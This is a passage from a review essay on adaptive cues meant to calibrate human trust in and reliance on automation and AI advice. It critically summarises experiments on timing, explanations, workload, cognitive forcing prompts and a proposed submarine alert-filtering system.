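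The paper prints this inequality reversed, but its description and examples fit the version here. In one case, the AI had an 85.4 percent chance of success. The network predicted that the participant would choose the AI with probability 65.7 percent with the cue and 34.9 percent without it. These probabilities were 19.7 and 50.5 points below the AI's chance of success, so the cue was predicted to reduce the gap by about 31 points. Pred-RC showed the cue, and the participant correctly chose the AI. A higher threshold makes cues rarer because each cue must be predicted to reduce the gap by more.

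In the experiment, people transcribed 60 distorted images of five characters each, like those websites use to block automated programs. For each image, they chose to type the answer themselves or let an AI do it. The cue was the AI's confidence. The images came from four sets that looked different, and Fukuchi and Yamada report that the AI was right on 90 percent of one set, 60 percent of another and none of the other two. They mixed the sets so that the AI was right half the time overall.

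The researchers first collected data from 151 people who saw cues on a random selection of tasks, at rates from 0 to 100 percent. The network, trained on these data, predicted people's choices with about 82 percent accuracy. Another 52 people then did the task with Pred-RC choosing when to show the cues. The main measure was an F-score, which is high when people give the AI most of the tasks it can do and few that it cannot.

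With random timing, the score fell as cues became rarer, but with Pred-RC it changed little, and this difference was significant (*p* = 0.007). This is better evidence for adaptive timing than the drone experiments provide, because only the timing of the cue differed.

The comparison with constant cueing is less direct because no separate group received a constant cue. The nearest equivalent is the people in the random condition who saw a cue on every task. Fukuchi and Yamada give no single figure for how many fewer cues people saw, because they set different target rates for different participants. At a target of 20 percent, which they used for at least one person, someone would see about 12 cues in 60 tasks instead of 60. The results suggest that people can do about as well with far fewer cues, but with 52 people spread over several rates, a moderate drop in performance could have gone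 unnoticed. The researchers also did not assign participants to the two methods at random, because the people in the random condition took part earlier.

The task may have suited Pred-RC unusually well. Many participants noticed that the AI did well on images with certain features, such as a blue background, and could use this knowledge without a cue. The network may have learned the same association too strongly. One participant saw the AI fail three times in a row and began to work by hand. The network still predicted a probability of about 96 percent that this person would give the next image to the AI, with or without a cue. Pred-RC therefore showed no cue, and the participant wrongly chose to work by hand.

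More basically, Pred-RC ignores how well the person can do the task. It tries to match the person's probability of choosing the AI to the AI's chance of success. But participants got about 84 percent right by hand, so when the AI had a 70 percent chance of success, they should always have done the task themselves. Someone who used the AI 70 percent of the time would succeed on only about 74 percent of such tasks. This mattered less in the experiment because the AI's estimated chance of success was usually close to either 0 or 100 percent.

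### When a classifier asks for help

Pred-RC needs a good estimate of the AI's chance of success. The image-labelling study by Warmsley and colleagues shows how much can depend on this estimate. When the classifier's confidence was low, a cue appeared asking for help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to label the image instead. With a trained confidence score in place of the ordinary one, people left half as many errors uncorrected and took over unnecessarily 4.1 times per 50 images instead of 9.4. The share of images with a correct final label rose from 90 to 95 percent, although the classifier was equally accurate in both cases.

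The requests also adapted to the person. At first, a request for help appeared when the classifier's confidence was below 50 percent. The program lowered this threshold by five points each time the person ignored a request and raised it by five each time they stepped in without one. This is sensible if people ignore requests because the requests are unnecessary, but if they ignore them because they trust the classifier too much, they get fewer warnings as a result. After three ignored requests, the threshold would be 35 percent, so a label with 40 percent confidence would no longer prompt a request.

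Okamura and Yamada's trigger does the opposite and keeps showing cues when a person over-trusts the system. Either response can be reasonable, because someone who ignores a warning may be complacent or may have learned that most warnings are false. The program needs data on whether the warnings were correct to distinguish these cases.

In a second round with eight other people, Warmsley and colleagues replaced the threshold with a neural network that estimated whether the person would help, based on the classifier's confidence and a prediction of the person's trust. The classifier could then ask when help was both needed and likely. The trained confidence score again produced better results than the ordinary one. However, both versions of the classifier adapted their requests in both rounds, so the study provides evidence for better self-assessment but not for adaptive triggers. The study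 also leaves open whether a classifier using this network would rarely prompt the people who most need it, since they may be the least likely to help.

### Explanations that depend on trust

Reliance is harder to detect with systems that give advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer already matches the AI's, an observer cannot tell whether they relied on it. Only cases where the two answers differ are informative, and a program can identify these only if people answer before they see the advice, which they rarely do in ordinary work.

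Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, used a different trigger, which was how much people said they trusted the AI. Non-experts answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

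People with higher trust were more likely to adopt the AI's answer on the next problem when it differed from their own. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. Across the trust levels, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated it from the average for each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people and problems, so it is a poor guide to how well trust predicts any one decision. The high correlation therefore need not contradict the weak links between stated trust and behaviour in the aviation studies.

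They then tested two kinds of explanation. The AI gave reasons for its answer when someone's trust was 4 or lower, and reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. The experiments had about 30 people per group for the science questions and 20 doctors per group for the diagnoses. Separate groups saw an explanation every time or not at all, so this is one of the few direct comparisons of an adaptive cue with the same cue shown constantly.

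When trust was high, the adaptive counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20 percent, compared with no explanation. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw counter-explanations than if they never did. The explanations in favour of the AI's answer showed a similar pattern, and doctors who saw them every time made less accurate decisions overall. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people who see explanations constantly may examine them less closely, and that misleading explanations may make people trust the others less.

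These results favour adaptive cues, but their advantage over constant cues is less certain than their advantage over no cues, because the significance tests compared adaptive explanations only with no explanation. The main comparisons also cover only moments when trust was low or high, and the explanations could affect which moments were included. For example, if counter-explanations lowered the trust of people who tended to accept wrong advice, those people would drop out of the high-trust comparison, and the remaining decisions would look better even if nobody had become more careful.

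Some of the benefit may have come from delay. People shown explanations supporting the AI's answer had to wait 15 seconds before answering, to encourage them to read. In a separate test on the science questions, a ten-second pause without any explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. No group had the pause every time, so it is unclear whether the adaptive timing contributed. Showing people with low trust the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds did not help, and the message was untrue because the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

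Most of these experiments used a simulated AI. Srinivasan and Thomason also ran a test with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which two groups of 30 people answered science questions. With adaptive explanations, over-reliance when trust was high fell from 56 to 42 percent, and under-reliance when trust was low fell from 65 to 44 percent. No group in this test saw explanations every time.

### Estimating trust without asking

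Asking people to rate their trust after every decision would be a nuisance in most jobs, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each person's work with the AI. One of their five methods moved the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome, which is in effect the delta rule from Strickland and colleagues' study. Others used the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, or the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's.

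None of the methods estimated trust well. The best correlation with people's trust ratings on new data was 0.51. No method had an F-score above 0.5 at detecting moments of low or high trust. A score of 0.5 could mean, for example, that half of the cues would appear at the wrong moments and half of the right moments would pass without one. The benefits found with reported trust may therefore shrink considerably if a program has to estimate trust instead.

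Warmsley and colleagues report much more accurate predictions, with a typical error of about two points on a 100-point scale. Their 16 participants were all engineers and scientists at one laboratory. Participants could see their previous and average ratings when giving a new one, which may have kept the ratings steady and easy to predict.

Models of how people learn might also do better. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) simulated how people use past experiences to decide whether to rely on an automated assistant in a drone search task. The model matched people's reliance decisions well, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability resembled their ratings. Lebiere and colleagues propose using the model's predictions of reliance to decide what information a system should show.

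Srinivasan and Thomason describe another approach, an algorithm by Bhatt and colleagues (2025) that uses each user's earlier results to learn directly which kind of support helps them. They object that the algorithm assumes people will keep responding to a given kind of support in the same way, although their trust may change.

### Knowing when the system is worse than the person

Even a perfect measure of trust would not be enough to detect overreliance, because high trust in a very good system is appropriate. A doctor who rates their trust in an AI at 9 out of 10 may be right to do so if it is correct 95 percent of the time, and a counter-explanation could then lead the doctor away from a correct diagnosis. The main weakness of the approach is that detecting overreliance also requires information about when the system is worse than the person.

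In the drone simulation, the researchers controlled the weather and the accuracy of the automatic inspection, so they knew that the system did worse in a storm. Real systems have to estimate their own accuracy, and Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee such estimates, especially in new situations. New situations are also when a person most needs a warning. If a system can reliably detect that the person would do better, handing over the task may be simpler than letting the person choose and then criticising the choice.

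The person's success rate is uncertain too. Okamura and Yamada used the same average for everyone, but someone who got only 45 percent right by hand would have been correct to use the drone in the storm. Trial runs could give individual estimates, though these would become less accurate as people improved or grew tired.

A wrong estimate of the system's success rate can do more harm than a missing cue. Suppose a system estimates its success rate at 80 percent when the true rate is 50 percent, and the person succeeds 75 percent of the time. A person who notices the problem and starts working by hand is making the right choice. But a trigger that also detects under-trust would compare 75 with 80 and produce a cue suggesting that the choice might be a mistake.

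Designers could avoid estimating these rates for every task by triggering cues when a known change in conditions affects how much people should trust the system. Forsey-Smerek, in *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems* (2022), tested this with 64 people in a simulated mission. Participants generally found the cues helpful but not necessary, and less useful when they appeared too often. Problems running the experiment prevented firm conclusions about whether the cues improved trust calibration. The method also requires designers to anticipate which changes will matter.

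The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver had detected that it had no valid satellite position, so a program with access to that status could have warned the officers whenever they copied the receiver's coordinates onto the chart.

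## What adaptive support adds to workload

A program that warned the Royal Majesty's officers about their GPS coordinates would also have given them more to do. An officer would have had to notice the warning, work out what it meant, compare the GPS with the Loran-C and then return to the watch. If people act on a cue, most of the work comes after it appears, so adaptive cues may not add less work than constant ones, even though they appear less often.

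### The work that follows a cue

Noticing a cue takes almost no time if the person is already looking at the display where it appears, and longer if they have to search for it. An instruction to compare two instruments takes less thought to interpret than a tone that could mean several things. The check that the cue prompts is often the largest part of the added work, and may take a minute for a doctor who has to look up a drug interaction.

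Returning to the earlier task takes work too. According to *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, an interrupted person has to form the intention to resume, remember where they stopped, and deal with the new task. People often forget to resume. When they do resume, they usually take longer and make more errors than they would have uninterrupted.

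*Opportune moments for task interruptions* found that people took 485 to 639 milliseconds longer on a step of a laboratory task when it followed an interruption, depending on where in the task the interruption came. The length of the interruption made no significant difference. This delay is trivial compared with a one-minute check. But in the simulation described in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, interruptions such as a telephone call significantly reduced controllers' awareness of the traffic. A cue to check one aircraft could likewise reduce a controller's awareness of the others.

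Suppose that *n* cues appear and each takes *a* seconds to notice and interpret. They lead to *m* checks that the person would otherwise have skipped. Each check takes *v* seconds, and returning to the earlier task takes *r*. The cues then add

*na* + *m*(*v* + *r*)

seconds of work, minus any time they save by making other checks unnecessary.

A supervisor could face 100 events and, without a cue, skip a necessary check on ten of them. A constant cue marks all 100 events, while an adaptive cue marks 20, including those ten. If *a* is 1 second, *v* is 20 seconds and *r* is 3 seconds, and the supervisor makes all ten checks in both cases, the constant cue adds 330 seconds of work and the adaptive cue adds 250. Showing the cue 80 percent less often therefore reduces the added work by only 24 percent.

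Checks that the supervisor should have been making anyway account for 230 of the adaptive cue's 250 seconds. If a study finds that a cue added no work, people may have ignored it, or it may have replaced other checks. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students who missed dangerous medicines had a lower cognitive load than those who did not, so a cue that made them check properly would probably have raised their load. Extra work is therefore not always a defect, but it is one when it comes from false cues or unclear messages, or when the person has no time for it.

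### An experiment on the timing of help

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, tested whether the timing of help matters when its content stays the same. They asked 32 people, recruited through a university, to answer general-knowledge questions. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and the browser recorded how often the mouse pointer hovered or changed vertical direction. Two models estimated overload from these signals. When the higher estimate passed a threshold, a message offered help. People who accepted could select any part of the question for a small language model, Llama 2 7B, to explain.

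The program adjusted the threshold after every question. If it had offered no help and the person answered wrongly, it lowered the threshold by four points, which made it more likely to offer help next time. If the person declined help and answered correctly, it raised the threshold by four points. Other outcomes led to smaller changes. In the mistimed condition, the program reversed every adjustment, and in the random condition, it changed the threshold by a random amount within the same range. After 20 calibration questions, everyone answered 20 questions in each condition, in random order.

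| Timing of help | Correct answers | Offers per 20 questions | Offers accepted | Effort rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to detected overload | 62% | 14.0 | 68% | 2.7 |
| Random | 55% | 11.2 | 44% | 3.2 |
| Mistimed | 51% | 11.5 | 39% | 3.2 |

Accuracy rose 21 points, from 41 percent on the calibration questions to 62 percent with matched help. That figure overstates the effect of timing. The calibration questions always came before the program began adapting to the person, so practice and help of any kind could account for part of the rise.

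Comparing matched timing with the mistimed and random conditions gives a better estimate, because the participants, sensors and available explanations were the same and only the rule for adjusting the threshold differed. Matched timing improved accuracy by about 10 points over mistimed help (95 percent interval 5 to 16) and 7 points over random help (2 to 12). The average number of offers did not differ significantly, but people accepted more of them when the timing was matched.

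Even this comparison may not isolate timing completely. Under the reversed rule, a wrong answer without help makes help even less likely on the next question, so the amount of help tends to move toward an extreme. The number of offers varied far more between people in the mistimed condition (a standard deviation of 7.8, against 4.3 with matched timing), so some people probably got an offer on nearly every question and others on hardly any. For them, the condition changed the amount of help as well as its timing.

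Liu and colleagues conclude that well-timed help reduced workload. People reported less effort with it and rated their own performance higher, but these are only two of the six parts of the NASA-TLX, and the paper gives no results for the other four. The blocks took about 18 minutes with well-timed help, 15 with random help and 18 with mistimed help. These differences were not significant, but times varied so much between people that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few minutes.

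Lower effort makes sense here because an explanation saves people from having to puzzle over a question. A warning about automation adds effort by prompting a check that the person was not going to make. The result is therefore good evidence that timing matters, but weak evidence that a cue against overreliance would reduce effort. The experiment also did not compare adaptive help with help that was always available.

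The program had data on whether each answer was right, and the overload models took account of whether the question was easy or hard. This information would be hard to get elsewhere.

### Handing tasks to the machine

Some adaptive systems reduce workload by taking over a task. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours did four simulated flight tasks at once. A program estimated their workload from a model that covered 192 combinations of task states. The program chose a task to automate when the estimate rose above an upper limit, and chose one to give back to the aviator when the estimate fell below a lower limit.

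Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, handoffs were voluntary, so a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the other two, the program made the handoff itself. The display was either transparent, with an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the limits, or opaque, with only the switches.

Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display significantly raised a composite of ten workload measures (*p* = 0.002), mainly through scores for multitasking and responding to warning lights. Voluntary and forced handoffs did not differ significantly on the composite (*p* = 0.205). Neither the display nor the type of handoff significantly affected the NASA-TLX or the ratings that aviators gave every 30 seconds during the task.

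But the direction of the display's effect is doubtful. Vogl and colleagues treated good performance as a sign of low workload and reversed the performance scores to match. With that reversal undone, average multitasking was better with the transparent display (about 0.80, against 0.63 with the opaque one), and responses to the lights were slightly better (67 against 65). By their rule, both differences suggest that the transparent display lowered workload. Aviators' average score for predicting what would happen next was also higher with the transparent display (about 0.6, against 0.3), yet the paper reports better prediction with the opaque one. The study is therefore poor support for its recommendation to make opaque displays the default.

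Voluntary handoffs showed no sign of adding workload compared with forced ones, even though a suggestion requires a decision that a forced handoff does not. The average NASA-TLX score was about 61 with voluntary handoffs and 62 with forced ones, although 24 people are too few to rule out a small increase.

Pilots also answered questions about the situation better when handoffs were voluntary, with an average comprehension score of 0.84, compared with 0.64 when they were not. Some of this advantage may come from a question about which tasks the program had recently automated, since people who had turned on the automation themselves would remember that more easily.

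With voluntary handoffs, aviators spent about half as much of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. But the automation performed that task at only about 80 percent, so looking at it less could equally reflect complacency. The study did not measure whether aviators caught the automation's mistakes, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

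Every session used adaptive automation, so the study cannot show whether adapting reduced workload. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, examined this in a meta-analysis of 35 studies published since 2000. Adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.5 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.75) compared with fixed automation or manual control. It also improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures by about 0.30.

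These studies examined moving work between a person and a machine, not cues. A busy person should feel less loaded when a machine takes over a task, but a cue leaves the task with the person. The average also combines comparisons against manual control with comparisons against fixed automation. Fixed automation is the harder test, because an adaptive system will tend to look good against manual control simply by doing some of the work. Johnson does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot separate the two comparisons. The intervals for workload, performance and safety all have exactly the same width, which would be a surprising coincidence, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

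Johnson found the smallest and least consistent benefits when poor performance triggered the change in automation. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues that the review cites, this type of automation sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with automation that responded to events or left the choice to the person. Johnson suggests that people may worry that the machine will take over whenever they perform poorly. A cue that appears after a mistake could cause the same worry, though the review provides no data on that.

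### Prompts that make people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's output. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that tested three versions. People had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it to appear, or choose whether and when to see it. Forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people rated the most effective versions lowest.

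Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing prompts in AI-assisted writing. They gave 214 people five tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers counted accepting faulty work as overreliance.

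Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference (*p* = 0.008). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load. However, neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt, so the what-if prompt may have increased overreliance rather than the assumptions prompt reducing it.

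In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt instead roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45, *p* = 0.002). But this analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. One possible explanation, which the published figures neither confirm nor rule out, is that the researchers coded the outcome backwards. If so, the assumptions prompt improved the odds by a factor of about 2.2, a much stronger result than the one they claim.

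Ratings of overall load did not differ significantly between the four groups (*p* = 0.39). People found the assumptions prompt less mentally demanding than the two prompts together, but rated the combination more helpful. As in the 2021 experiment, people's opinions of a prompt were a poor guide to how well it worked.

The assumptions prompt also gave people more information than the what-if prompt. It included a list of possible assumptions for each step, written by an AI model, and people could pick from these. The what-if prompt used the same template for every plan. The list of assumptions may have helped by drawing attention to weak steps, regardless of the kind of thinking it encouraged.

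Extra work does not guarantee a better answer. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 34 employees of a large company to answer personnel questions with the help of AI drafts, half of which contained false or unsupported statements. Depending on the group, forcing functions made people write their own answer first, made them read the source document first, or highlighted relevant sentences in it. They improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from faulty drafts. Some people wrote a correct answer themselves but then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted.

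All of these prompts appeared regardless of what people did. An adaptive version might appear only when someone accepts a plan without opening the source document. That would spare careful readers the extra step, but these experiments do not show whether people would catch as many errors.

### Relying on the cue

People who get used to a cue may treat its absence as proof that nothing is wrong. The best evidence comes from the prescribing experiment, in which students missed far more dangerous medicines when the constant alerts failed to flag them than when the alerts were off.

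A missing adaptive cue is harder to interpret than a missing constant cue. A constant cue is missing only when the system has detected no problem, but an adaptive cue may also be missing because the system has detected a problem and predicts that the person will deal with it. Someone who does not know this could take the missing cue to mean that there is no problem.

Suppose that a person working alone catches a share *d* of failures, and that a cue appears for a share *s* of the rest. If the person acts on every cue and keeps checking as before, the share they catch is

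*d* + (1 − *d*)*s*.

With *d* at 70 percent and *s* at 60 percent, this comes to 88 percent. If the person stops checking and waits for the cue, and its detection rate stays the same, they catch only 60 percent of failures, which is worse than having no cue. A trigger would give some protection if it detected when someone had stopped looking and produced more cues as they checked less, but not if it depended on people behaving as they did during its development.

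The evidence that people wait for adaptive help comes from interviews. In Liu and colleagues' study, one participant said "I kept waiting for it" about a block with less help, and another described being frustrated when no help came. These remarks show that people can form expectations about a cue within an hour, but not how often waiting leads to mistakes. Waiting is also riskier when cues come late, as the adaptive cues did in the simulation with five uncrewed aircraft.

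Unpredictable timing can also reduce trust. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study rated the system's dependability at an average of 3.6 with matched timing, 3.3 with random timing and 3.1 with mistimed help. The conditions differed only in when help appeared, and the researchers had not told participants what triggered it. Johnson describes a study in which people distrusted automation that changed modes too often or for no clear reason, and recommends displaying the reason for each change. That advice is plausible, but the Army study gives it little support. Its transparent display, which showed the workload estimate behind each handoff, did not significantly increase trust (*p* = 0.098). Reading the reasons also takes time, so displaying one for every change can add to the workload.

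Systems can also be wrong about the person's state. With matched timing, Liu and colleagues' program agreed with people's reports of whether they needed help on only 61 percent of questions. It missed about a fifth of the questions on which people said they needed help. These mistakes do little harm in a quiz, because people can decline an unwanted offer and a wrong answer has no consequences. They would matter much more in a system that controls which warnings a person sees.

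*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes such a system for submarines. A sailor who monitors the ship's network can get more alerts than anyone could read, many of them about software settings that the crew cannot fix at sea. The system would estimate the crew's workload from data the submarine already records, and would count it as high if, for example, more than 15 vessels were nearby or the submarine made three or more manoeuvres in an hour. When workload is high, the AI would handle more of the low-risk alerts itself and show the sailor only the most serious. A separate estimate of the risk of attack would lower the threshold for showing an alert when the submarine has active outside connections.

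This is only a proposal, and it rests on what Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis, that such data can predict when people review alerts badly. The estimate would also apply to the whole control room, so it could be wrong for a sailor who has little to do while everyone else is busy.

An attacker might also be able to exploit the workload estimate. Conklin and colleagues warn that attackers could influence the number of alerts, and they exclude the number of non-cyber alerts from their rules for estimating load. Yet their system description lists alert volume as an input. If a flood of harmless alerts made the crew look overloaded, the system might hide more of the alerts that could reveal the attack.

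Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their system could cause complacency. If the AI handles more alerts whenever the sailor is busy, the sailor may learn to approve whatever it does. Conklin and colleagues therefore propose keeping a record of every hidden alert to inspect later, and regularly making the sailor review a sample of the AI's decisions. In the flight simulations, temporarily returning a task to pilots improved their monitoring, but not when their other work was hard, so the timing of these reviews could matter. The reviews would also add back some of the work the system had removed.
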